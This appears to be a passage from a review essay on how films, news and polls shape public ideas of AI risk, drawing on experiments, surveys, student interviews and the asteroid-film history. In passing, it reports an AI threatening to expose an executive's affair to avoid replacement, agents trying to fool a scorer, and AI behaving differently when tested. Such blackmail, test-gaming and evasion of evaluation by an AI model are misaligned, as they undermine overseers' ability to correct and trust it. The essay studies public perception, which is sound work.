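Bingaman's alarming text was a single sentence, and Hoes and Gilardi used headlines. In their 2026 study of humanlike wording, Hou and colleagues gave one group of 97 people much more to read: excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a report by Anthropic on experiments in which its AI, Claude, threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

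Afterwards, these readers were much more negative about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing, but describing AI in humanlike terms in neutral articles made little or no difference.

The change in views on society is convincing because people answered the same question before and after reading. The result for safety testing is weaker because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about it the second time, which may explain some of the change. Their comparison of humanlike and plainer wording avoids this problem because both groups answered the same questions, but they made no such comparison for the danger text.

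The readers' answers about humans losing control of AI were inconclusive, but Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The two results are compatible, because the questions were different and 97 people are too few to rule out a modest change. Still, they show that a text can make people think worse of AI without clearly persuading them of the particular danger it describes.

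The reading test in this experiment is the closest these studies come to measuring understanding. People answered three multiple-choice questions after each of the three articles, and the researchers kept only those who got at least seven of the nine right. One question was about the meaning of "goal drift" (an AI's objectives gradually moving away from their original purpose), and another was about how an AI might seek power. At least 97 of the 100 people who read about AI's dangers passed, so ordinary readers with no background in computer science can follow such material. The test didn't measure what they already knew, or whether they could explain the argument a week later.

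Reading about the dangers may also have made people describe a chatbot in more humanlike terms. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the figure they give for its strength, 2.671, is lower than one they call weak in their next paragraph.

### American opinion in autumn 2026

All of these experiments took place before the attack on Hugging Face, and polls since then show that Americans are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76 percent) and Republicans (54 percent) said too fast. About 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Associated Press story on the poll, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence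 is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), describes a loss of control over AI as "once the stuff of science fiction".

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked directly about extinction and policy:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Could future AI threaten human survival? | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| Which harm to humanity concerns you more? | 52% people using AI to do harm, 33% AI agents acting on their own |
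| Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? | 53% more harm, 34% more good |

Other polls from September also found widespread worry. In Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), about two-thirds of people saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, but would rather slow its development than stop it. The parties differ more on how serious the danger is. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

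Question wording can change such figures considerably, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, but 37 percent chose the middle answer, which not every survey offers. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys. Americans aren't typical of the world, however. Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries.

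In the poll, 73 percent of people were concerned about human survival, yet extinction came last in the message test. The year between the two may explain part of the difference. The tasks also differed, since a person can express concern about every risk in a poll and still choose a message about jobs over three others. The Seismic Foundation's own surveys in 2025 showed the same pattern. Around 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI, yet AI ranked low when people listed the most important problems.

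Communicators who want more Americans to worry about extinction or support safety standards are therefore addressing many people who already do. The message test, despite its weaknesses, might be more useful to those who want people to act on that worry. Apart from the reading test, these studies offer little guidance on how to explain why an AI might resist its makers. That test suggests that a few clear articles can teach the basic ideas.

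The polls also give some reason to doubt that *The Terminator* dominates people's fears. Quinnipiac's respondents had recently heard warnings about rogue AI agents, but more of them feared what people would do with AI than feared rogue AI, which is closer to *Slaughterbots* than to Skynet. But a poll can't show what people imagine when they say AI could threaten human survival. Someone thinking of an army of androids and someone thinking of a machine that makes paperclips may both be counted as "very concerned".

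## Interviews in Budapest on how films shape people's ideas of AI futures

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 students at universities in Budapest about how they pictured the future of AI. They interviewed 30 between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. The students were 19 to 23 years old and studied subjects outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Only 15 of them liked science fiction.

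The interviewers asked each student to imagine a good and a bad future involving AI and robots, however unlikely. Separately, they asked what the student expected to happen. A poll about expectations alone would not show that someone could describe a robot war in detail without believing it would happen.

### Detailed disasters and vague improvements

Most students easily imagined bad futures. One described everything in flames and a civil war between humans and robots, and added that this was probably from a film whose title he didn't know. Others imagined a dictatorship of machines, or people sitting at home with nothing useful to do, as in *WALL-E*. Their descriptions of good futures were usually short and abstract. One student said that healthcare and education would be much better and every country safer. The most common theme was an easier life, with robots doing the cooking and the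 dishes.

Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. More than half of the students said the bad future was easier to talk about, and one explained that a story in which everyone is happy has less potential for drama. Students cited only a few films as examples of a good future, including *Elysium*, in which the rich live comfortably on a space station above a ruined Earth. Some drew on the pleasant opening scenes of films, before the trouble starts.

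The interviews are better evidence that the gap exists than that films cause it. Vicsek and Pinter define the gap as arising from the spread of dystopian stories, especially science fiction. But they didn't ask about a technology with fewer frightening films, so they can't rule out that people simply find disasters easier to describe than improvements. They also gave no figures when comparing how vividly students described the two futures, so the size of the gap is hard to judge.

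The students could describe a disaster, but none of the bad futures that Vicsek and Pinter quote includes a reason for the machines to turn on people. Knowing how such stories go wouldn't help the students explain misalignment.

### A title in place of a description

Roughly a third of the students used a film title as shorthand. One student, when asked to imagine a distant bad future, answered "Like the Matrix!" and expected the interviewer to know the rest. Films appeal to people who explain AI risk because they convey ideas this quickly. But the shorthand can hide a misunderstanding if two people remember the film differently, as with HAL.

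Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without being asked about it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had brought it up themselves. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may draw on science fiction even if they feel unaffected by it. That is likely, but mentioning a film doesn't show that it changed anyone's opinion, since people also mention films to reject them.

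Some students knew the stories without having seen the films. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," one said. Another never watched science fiction but had picked up the idea of a machine takeover from other people and internet jokes. Someone who knows *The Terminator* this way may never have heard about the attempt to switch Skynet off, so a speaker may need to explain the plot rather than just name the film.

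### Expecting a milder version

The students rarely treated films as forecasts. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six called it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems. One said such films have "a little bit of truth in them" but are "terribly amplified". Students often said that films exaggerate to attract an audience, and they expected the same problems in less extreme forms.

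Scaling down what a film shows is sensible if the film exaggerates everything, but *The Terminator* exaggerates the androids while understating the opponent's intelligence. A viewer who scales the whole film down will wrongly expect a smaller robot war.

Students also tended to place the worst futures 100 to 200 years away. Vicsek and Pinter worry that this makes people less motivated to act now. Someone could accept the whole argument for AI risk and still see no need for safety tests this decade. They also suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble a film plot, as Piper feared. A few students had even become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative.

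### Before and after ChatGPT

In the first round, many students had never used an advanced AI system. Several mentioned assistants such as Siri but didn't consider them real AI. Students' ideas about AI often came mainly from science fiction. By the second round, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair decisions by AI. The belief, common in the first round, that machines would not match human creativity for the foreseeable future had largely disappeared.

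After using AI, some students found the films more believable because machines can already talk fluently, while others thought these machines showed how much the films exaggerate. Many still found futures hard to imagine, and the good futures they described often looked much like the present with better gadgets.

The two rounds involved different students, and a lot of news about AI appeared between them, so personal use may not explain the whole change. The second round ended 17 months before the attack on Hugging Face, so students interviewed today could describe a rogue AI without mentioning a film.

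### Kitzinger's view of the audience

The media researcher Jenny Kitzinger has long argued that scientists and officials underestimate audiences. For *Science fiction fears?*, Hughes and Kitzinger (2008) held 20 discussion groups with 133 people in England and Wales about genetically modified crops, stem cell research and nanotechnology, which works with extremely small structures. Participants named more than 40 books and films, but only one group clearly confused fiction with fact. Its members thought that a human clone would be the same age as the original, think the same thoughts and blink at the same time. After hearing an explanation, they complained that cloning films were the only education they got.

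The technology that people in the groups associated most with science fiction, nanotechnology, worried them least. Many knew it mainly from fiction such as *Star Trek*. GM food worried them most, although they could hardly name a story about it. They distrusted the companies that sold it and remembered earlier food scares. Three technologies are too few to show that fiction reassures people, but this pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if science fiction were the main cause of public fear.

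People who took a fictional warning seriously usually cited real events to support it, such as the thalidomide scandal or the invasion of Iraq. SCARR, the British research network behind the project, describes references to fiction as "hooks" for concerns about the social and political side of technology. Other participants used fiction to mock a fear. One woman laughed at the phrase "Frankenstein foods" because it made her think of monster carrots chasing people down the street.

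*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a review in Hungarian by one of the Budapest researchers, reports that Kitzinger later called science fiction an alibi. Scientists can dismiss the public's fears without debating them by blaming those fears on films. Critics of the campaign against killer robots did something similar when they accused it of scaremongering.

Kitzinger's account explains why a student can describe a war against robots without expecting one. Vicsek and Pinter add that knowing a film is fiction doesn't give people another picture of the future. One of their students thought first of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, then decided that the future would not be like that. People can correct themselves this way only if they remember that the idea came from a film, which some of Butler's students did not. Hughes and Kitzinger also warn that people like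 to present themselves as sophisticated viewers, so their accounts of a film's influence may be unreliable.

The two studies differ most on good futures. The British groups found plenty of hope in fiction. They noted that *Star Trek* had flip phones before anyone could buy one, and they often considered fictional benefits realistic and fictional dangers laughable. Science fiction can therefore offer attractive visions of the future, at least for some technologies. But apart from medical advances, many of the improvements people looked forward to were modest, and Hughes and Kitzinger remark that "problems of parking loomed large". Hopeful stories had not led the British groups to imagine a very different society. The Budapest students, who pictured dishwashing robots, had not imagined one either.

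### What a film about a robot made clearer

An experiment can separate a film's effect from everything else a person has seen, which interviews can't do. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two full-length films. In *Robot and Frank*, an aging jewel thief with mild dementia becomes friends with the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has nothing to do with robots, is about a man who claims to be building a time machine.

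Afterwards, students who had seen *Robot and Frank* reported a clearer understanding of humanlike service robots. They scored 1.00 point higher on a scale from 1 to 5, a large difference for one evening's viewing, and still scored 0.97 points higher about two weeks later.

"Understanding" here means how clear the students felt their idea was. They rated seven statements about robots that help elderly people, such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". Nobody asked them to name the chores or checked whether real robots could do them, so a student with a completely false idea could have scored 5. Griffin's geology analogies likewise raised students' expectations of understanding but not their test scores.

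A similar experiment with *The Terminator* might therefore produce a clear and lasting idea of AI that is wrong about self-awareness. *Robot and Frank* could teach something more useful. Its robot helps with burglaries on the grounds that a project is good for Frank's health, which is a good example of misalignment. However, none of the published sample questions would show whether a viewer had noticed it.

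The film had no clear overall effect on whether students would use such a robot. Those who had seen it scored 0.16 points higher on willingness, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Appel and colleagues nevertheless report an indirect effect, which they calculate in three steps:

1. Seeing the film raised clarity by 1.00 point.
2. Each extra point of clarity went with 0.38 points more agreement that such robots fitted the student's own values.
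3. Each extra point of that agreement went with 0.79 points more willingness to use one.

Multiplying these gives 1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79, or 0.30 points. The first step is good evidence of cause and effect because students were assigned to films at random. The other two steps are correlations between students' answers, and a student who already liked robots might have given high ratings throughout. Appel and colleagues also suggest that a clearer idea of a technology may put some people off it, which could cancel out the benefit.

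### Years of watching science fiction

One film is a small part of what most people have seen. Cultivation researchers study whether long exposure to a medium gradually brings people's beliefs closer to what it shows. For example, they test whether people who watch a lot of violence on television overestimate real crime. They first studied television as a whole and later particular genres, including science fiction.

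Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) applied this approach in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. In autumn 2020 they questioned 1,205 of the 1,936 Americans who had taken part in the Skynet picture survey that March. A separate online survey in February 2024 asked 1,015 Americans about two technologies that don't yet exist, uploading a human mind to a computer and terraforming (making another planet fit to live on). Both surveys asked how often people watched science fiction and offered four answers, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day.

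The table shows how much people's answers differed, on average, for each step up in viewing, after allowing for characteristics such as age and education.

| Opinion | Scale | Difference per step |
|---|---|---|
| Support for AI, March 2020 | 0–4 | +0.04, could be chance |
| Support for AI, autumn 2020, allowing for earlier support | 0–4 | +0.02, could be chance |
| Support for mind uploading | 0–4 | +0.31 |
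| Support for terraforming | 0–4 | +0.16 |
| Belief that people will develop terraforming | 0–3 | +0.08 |

The most frequent viewers are three steps above the least frequent, so they would score about 0.9 points higher for mind uploading. Viewing frequency had no clear overall link with the belief that people will develop mind uploading. None of these results suggests that watching a lot of science fiction turns people against technology in general.

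Brewer and colleagues did find differences among frequent viewers. Among people who followed technology news closely, those who watched the most science fiction had an estimated support for AI of 2.89, compared with 2.30 for those who watched the least. But among frequent viewers, the estimate was 1.77 for those who regularly talked about technology and 2.65 for those who seldom did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that mostly favourable news made fiction's friendly machines more convincing, while conversations focused on the frightening ones. They didn't record any conversations, so this is a guess. The estimates also describe people at the extremes, and the combinations of news, talk and viewing explained less than 1 percent of the variation in support.

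Other surveys link science fiction with more negative views. Pintér describes a 2015 survey of 1,541 Americans by Liang and Lee, in which people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of robots and AI. In Young and Carpenter's survey, heavy viewers were also more opposed to autonomous weapons. These findings could all be true, because a person can fear AI and still support developing it, or support AI but not armed robots.

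As in Young and Carpenter's survey, people chose what to watch, so the films may not have caused these links. Brewer and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for each person's earlier opinion, but the 2024 survey questioned people only once, so it can't show whether the viewing or the opinion came first. Asking about science fiction in general also groups *Star Trek* fans with *Terminator* fans, though the two may have learned very different things about machines.

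Brewer and colleagues also asked people for the first thing that came to mind about AI. About 11 percent mentioned science fiction, but only 35 of the 1,936 mentioned the Terminator or Skynet. Many more said "robots". The Terminator came up more readily in Budapest, perhaps because the interviewers there had asked about a bad future and the film is easy to recall when the subject is danger.

### New stories about good futures

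If people find good futures hard to imagine because they have few stories about them, one remedy is to write more. The Future of Life Institute runs a Worldbuilding Competition in which teams imagine a plausible, positive world in 2045. In one entry, AI distributes goods fairly, and in another it argues for peace. The institute also helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest for television scripts about AI that is used fairly. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's work on futures, told Hilden that people can't steer toward good futures they haven't imagined.

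The student who said that happy people make a dull story had identified the main difficulty in showing a good AI future on film. One of the winning scripts is set in a town where AI serves everyone equally, and its plot begins with a murder. Viewers could still see a good future in the background. But several of the films the Budapest students knew also had a pleasant world in the background, and the students remembered the disaster better.

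Vicsek and Pinter favour backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to find the steps that would lead there. Vicsek helped to conduct such an exercise with AI experts, who imagined an AI closely tied to well-being, nature and justice. The exercise shows that experts can produce a detailed good future when someone organises the discussion, but not that the public would remember it. Vicsek and Pinter acknowledge that such visions must first reach people outside expert workshops.

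The evidence that new stories would change audiences is indirect. Even the likeable robot in Appel's experiment didn't clearly make people more willing to use one. Hilden also cites research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people's expectations of a chatbot affected their conversations with it. Those who expected it to be manipulative tended to have hostile exchanges with it. But this finding doesn't show that a television drama would change people's expectations.

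A hopeful story might also make people trust AI more than it deserves. Vicsek and Pinter warn that positive visions could whitewash technology companies, and they want competing visions that people can argue about. Another concern for anyone explaining AI risk is that viewers who see only the happy result may worry less without understanding the danger any better. A story could avoid this by showing how people kept control, for example how they discovered that a system had learned the wrong goal and could still correct it. This would also give the writers a source of conflict other than a murder.

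## The Day After Tomorrow and the asteroid films of 1998

Researchers questioned people before and after *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which climate change brings on a sudden ice age. Nobody seems to have asked filmgoers about AI before they saw *The Terminator* in 1984. Svoboda (2024), in *The Enduring Influence Of “The Day After Tomorrow,” 20 Years Later*, recalls that the climate film earned nearly $70 million in its first four days and that some premieres had environmental activists and voter registration tables.

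### A real current and an invented ice age

The film's disaster starts from a real scientific idea. Warm surface water flows north through the Atlantic, cools, sinks and returns south at depth, which keeps north-western Europe milder than it would otherwise be. Melting ice adds fresh water, which is lighter than salt water and so sinks less easily, and enough of it could weaken or stop the circulation. In 2004 climate scientists took this possibility seriously but were very unsure how likely it was. *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) mentions a study in which several experts refused to estimate the chance of abrupt climate change because the science was too uncertain.

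The film keeps this cause but invents the speed. The current fails and much of the Northern Hemisphere freezes within days, whereas scientists who call a climate change "abrupt" often mean abrupt on a geological timescale. The film also spreads the disaster well beyond the Atlantic, with snow in Delhi and giant hailstones in Tokyo. A careful speaker could still use it to explain the role of fresh water and the current, leaving out the timetable.

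### Who became more concerned

*Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (Leiserowitz, 2004) reported two national surveys in the United States, one a week before the film's release and the other four weeks later, when it had played for three full weekends. The second survey included extra people who had seen the film, so that Leiserowitz could compare them with people who hadn't. He concluded that the film had a considerable impact on how its viewers perceived the risk of global warming.

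Viewers who became more worried didn't necessarily understand climate change better. According to the National Science Foundation (2004), which funded the research, the study set out to test whether the film would change how likely and how severe people thought the effects of climate change would be, and whether they would start to imagine a sudden catastrophe instead of gradual warming. Viewers who made that change could have become more worried by adopting the film's main mistake.

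Leiserowitz also found that many Americans said they were concerned about global warming, whether or not they had seen the film, but fewer actively worried about it. This difference helps explain why people call global warming serious in polls but rank it low among their priorities, much as they do with the risk of extinction from AI.

Viewers may have differed from everyone else before seeing the film, as in the surveys of science-fiction fans. Comparing the whole country before and after the release avoids this problem but can hide a real effect. If one adult in ten saw a film and each of them became 0.2 points more concerned, the national average would rise by only 0.02 points.

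Lowe and colleagues dealt with the problem differently, by questioning the same people twice. On five visits to a cinema in Norwich, England, between 5 and 12 June 2004, they gave 404 people a questionnaire before the film and a nearly identical one straight afterwards, and 301 of them gave usable answers. Few of these people had come because of the subject; about 74 percent said they liked the trailer, and only 5 percent said they were interested in films about climate or the environment.

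Their average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 5. About 26 percent became more concerned, 12 percent less concerned, and 61 percent gave the same answer. They also became more concerned about the loss of species and about radioactive waste, which has nothing to do with the plot. Their answers about terrorism, AIDS, poverty and genetically modified crops didn't clearly change, so they weren't simply rating everything higher the second time. The film seems to have left them uneasy about the environment in general.

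Yet people also thought they were slightly less likely to experience climate change in their lifetime. The average fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 8 (absolutely certain). Lowe and colleagues summarise this as a reduced belief in extreme events, but their figures are for climate change in general. They asked about the sudden kind of change shown in the film only afterwards, and the average answer was 4.34, near the middle of the scale.

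Viewers may have taken the ice age as a picture of climate change, found it unbelievable, and then found real climate change less believable too. The Budapest students who expected a milder version of every film disaster did something similar. But both changes in Norwich were small, and the study had no comparison group that watched a different film. A quarter of the people who started the survey didn't finish it, and they may have been the ones the film affected least.

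### What they remembered and what they did

Eighty-three percent of the Norwich viewers chose fresh water flowing into the North Atlantic as the main cause of the sudden change in the film. Only 30 percent chose greenhouse gases, the part of the story that people can do something about, and 16 percent chose damage to the ozone layer, a common confusion. (People could choose more than one cause.) So most viewers had followed the plot, but nobody tested whether they understood the real climate any better.

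After the film, 44 percent of viewers said they already did things to reduce climate change and would try to do more. Another 25 percent hadn't thought about it before but would try small things, such as driving less. About 15 percent wanted to act but didn't know enough, and fewer than 3 percent planned to join an environmental group or lobby the government. Lowe and colleagues write that people were more motivated than before the film, but they give these figures only for after the film. Viewers also gave these answers in a cinema foyer, where it is easy to promise action.

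Lowe and colleagues held three discussion groups a month later to find out whether the effect had lasted. Only eleven people came, and they may have cared more about the environment than most. Even so, their sense of urgency had faded. One man now recycled more but expected his concern to fade until something else revived it. Another participant wanted to help but said, "I like my car." Someone else compared the film to *28 Days Later*, a horror film that had left him wondering for about a month how he would survive if the whole country turned into zombies.

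Several people did say they had learned something from the film, for instance that global warming could make some regions colder or drive people across borders. Others knew it was fiction but were frustrated that they couldn't tell "where the truth ended and Hollywood started". A warning about which specific parts were false, of the kind that worked with history films, might have helped. One participant suggested adding a sentence at the end about what viewers could do.

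### Did asteroid films win over Congress?

*The Day After Tomorrow* shows how a film can affect individual viewers. People who defend comparing AI risk to *The Terminator* sometimes claim a larger effect for two 1998 films, which they say helped win government support for finding dangerous asteroids. In *Deep Impact*, astronauts try to stop a comet while a lottery decides who gets a place in the shelters. In *Armageddon*, oil drillers land on an asteroid the size of Texas and blow it up.

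The claim comes partly from Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. Ord said in a podcast interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020), that astronomers first won bipartisan support in Congress, and that a comet's crash into Jupiter and the two films then "helped to cement public interest". He thought the astronomers had been a bit lucky, and was not optimistic that the same would happen with other threats. Popular Science's *What Hollywood gets wrong—and surprisingly right—about saving the world from killer asteroids* goes further, saying the films arguably helped convince some members of Congress to make NASA find 90 percent of the large objects near Earth within ten years.

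Most of the dates below come from *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (1998) by Clark Chapman, an astronomer who took part in many of the events.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 1990 | A House committee tells NASA to study how to find and deflect dangerous asteroids |
| Early 1992 | A NASA committee proposes a worldwide telescope search |
| July 1994 | Comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hits Jupiter, and Congress asks NASA for a search plan |
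| August 1995 | NASA sends Congress the plan but advises against starting it, for lack of money |
| By March 1998 | NASA's strategic plan includes finding 90 percent of large asteroids in ten years |
| 11 March 1998 | Astronomers announce that a mile-wide asteroid might hit Earth in 2028, and a correction follows the next day |
| Early May 1998 | *Deep Impact* opens |
| 21 May 1998 | The House holds a hearing on asteroids |
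| Early July 1998 | *Armageddon* opens |
| 14 July 1998 | NASA announces an office for near-Earth objects |

The films can't have started the search or set its target. David Morrison, the NASA astronomer who led the 1992 study, writes that after the 1994 impact the House science committee asked for a plan to find 90 percent of the large objects within a decade. He credits George Brown, the committee's leading member on the subject. That was four years before either film. These also weren't the first asteroid films, though Ord thought they were. *Meteor* came out in 1979, and nothing in Chapman's history suggests that it led Congress to act.

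NASA also seems to have found extra money before the films could have had much effect. *Asteroids* (1998), NASA's summary of the May hearing, held about two weeks after *Deep Impact* opened, reports that the agency had already doubled its search budget to $3 million a year. The Christian Science Monitor's *If Asteroids Drop In, Will We See Them Coming?* reported on the day of the hearing that, following a March meeting of researchers, NASA was already considering an office like the one it created in July, although the July office looks like a response to *Armageddon*.

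According to *Prepared Statement By NASA Administrator Bolden at a House Hearing*, discoveries of near-Earth asteroids did rise sharply from 1998. But much of the early rise came from LINEAR, a new search program in New Mexico that was already running before *Deep Impact* opened. By mid-1998, LINEAR accounted for more than half of the world's discoveries.

The dates are still consistent with a smaller effect. The films could have made it easier to keep the search going and to ask for more money, and their publicity began before they opened. The hearing led to draft legislation, which may be what Popular Science is referring to, though in October Chapman couldn't yet tell what difference it would make to NASA's programs. He wrote that the films were "beginning to force more serious consideration" of the hazard. Morrison (2002), in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids*, told Congress that ten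 years earlier there had been very little support outside the House committee. This suggests that support had grown by 2002, and the films may have contributed.

The false alarm, the hearing and both films fell within four months, so the dates alone can't separate the films' effect from that of a front-page report about a real asteroid. Chapman credits the false alarm with reviving interest in Congress. His history places the hearing just before the release of both films, but this is a slip, because he mentioned *Deep Impact*'s box-office takings when he testified. Ord's account, in which the films strengthened existing support, is plausible, but the claim that they persuaded Congress to act gets the order of events mostly wrong.

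### An expert corrects Deep Impact

Chapman's (1998) testimony, *The Threat of Impact by Near-Earth Asteroids*, shows how a speaker can use a film that gets the danger wrong. He told the committee that an object like the comet in *Deep Impact* could cause mass extinctions, but that one arrives perhaps once in 100 million years and people could do little about it. He said the danger worth spending money on was an asteroid about a mile wide, which could ruin harvests around the world and kill billions. He added that the film had probably already earned more than the whole asteroid search would cost, about $60 million over 15 years.

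*Armageddon* was much less accurate. Its asteroid is impossibly large, and NASA discovers it only 18 days before impact. The film also presents a heroic mission with a bomb as the solution, whereas astronomers in 1998 wanted more telescopes. These errors probably did little harm to policy, because scientists had worked out a plan years earlier and could give politicians alarmed by the film a report with a target and a cost.

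### Why AI is a harder case

No comparable plan exists for AI, because experts disagree about how large the danger is and what would reduce it. Astronomers could estimate that an American had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an asteroid impact, similar to the chance of dying in an airliner crash. They could also measure their progress, and by May 1998 they had found about 12 percent of the estimated 2,000 large asteroids that could strike Earth. Scientists did argue about remedies. The physicist Edward Teller wanted to practise deflecting asteroids with bombs, while the astronomer Carl Sagan feared that somebody might use the same technology to steer one into Earth. Sagan even wondered whether astronomers should stop looking for such asteroids, because the military might respond dangerously to a discovery, but he accepted that impacts were a serious danger.

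The asteroid danger was also easy to see. Chapman complains of a "giggle factor" that made officials reluctant to touch the subject, much as Piper feared ridicule for AI risk. Then the comet left marks as large as the Earth on Jupiter, which people could see from their gardens with small telescopes. The attack on Hugging Face was a real event too, but people still dispute what to infer from it about the chance of a catastrophe. Climate change lies in between, since the Norwich groups talked about weather they had experienced.

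An asteroid also has no goals and doesn't change course when watched, so once astronomers know its orbit they can calculate where it will be decades later. An AI system might behave differently when it detects a test, and the July agents spent days trying to fool a scorer that didn't exist. Mistakes about the cause of the danger therefore do more harm with AI. People who learned from *Armageddon* that killer asteroids are the size of Texas can still see the point of looking for them, but if *The Terminator* taught them that machines become dangerous when they wake up, they may see no reason to test a machine that hasn't woken up.
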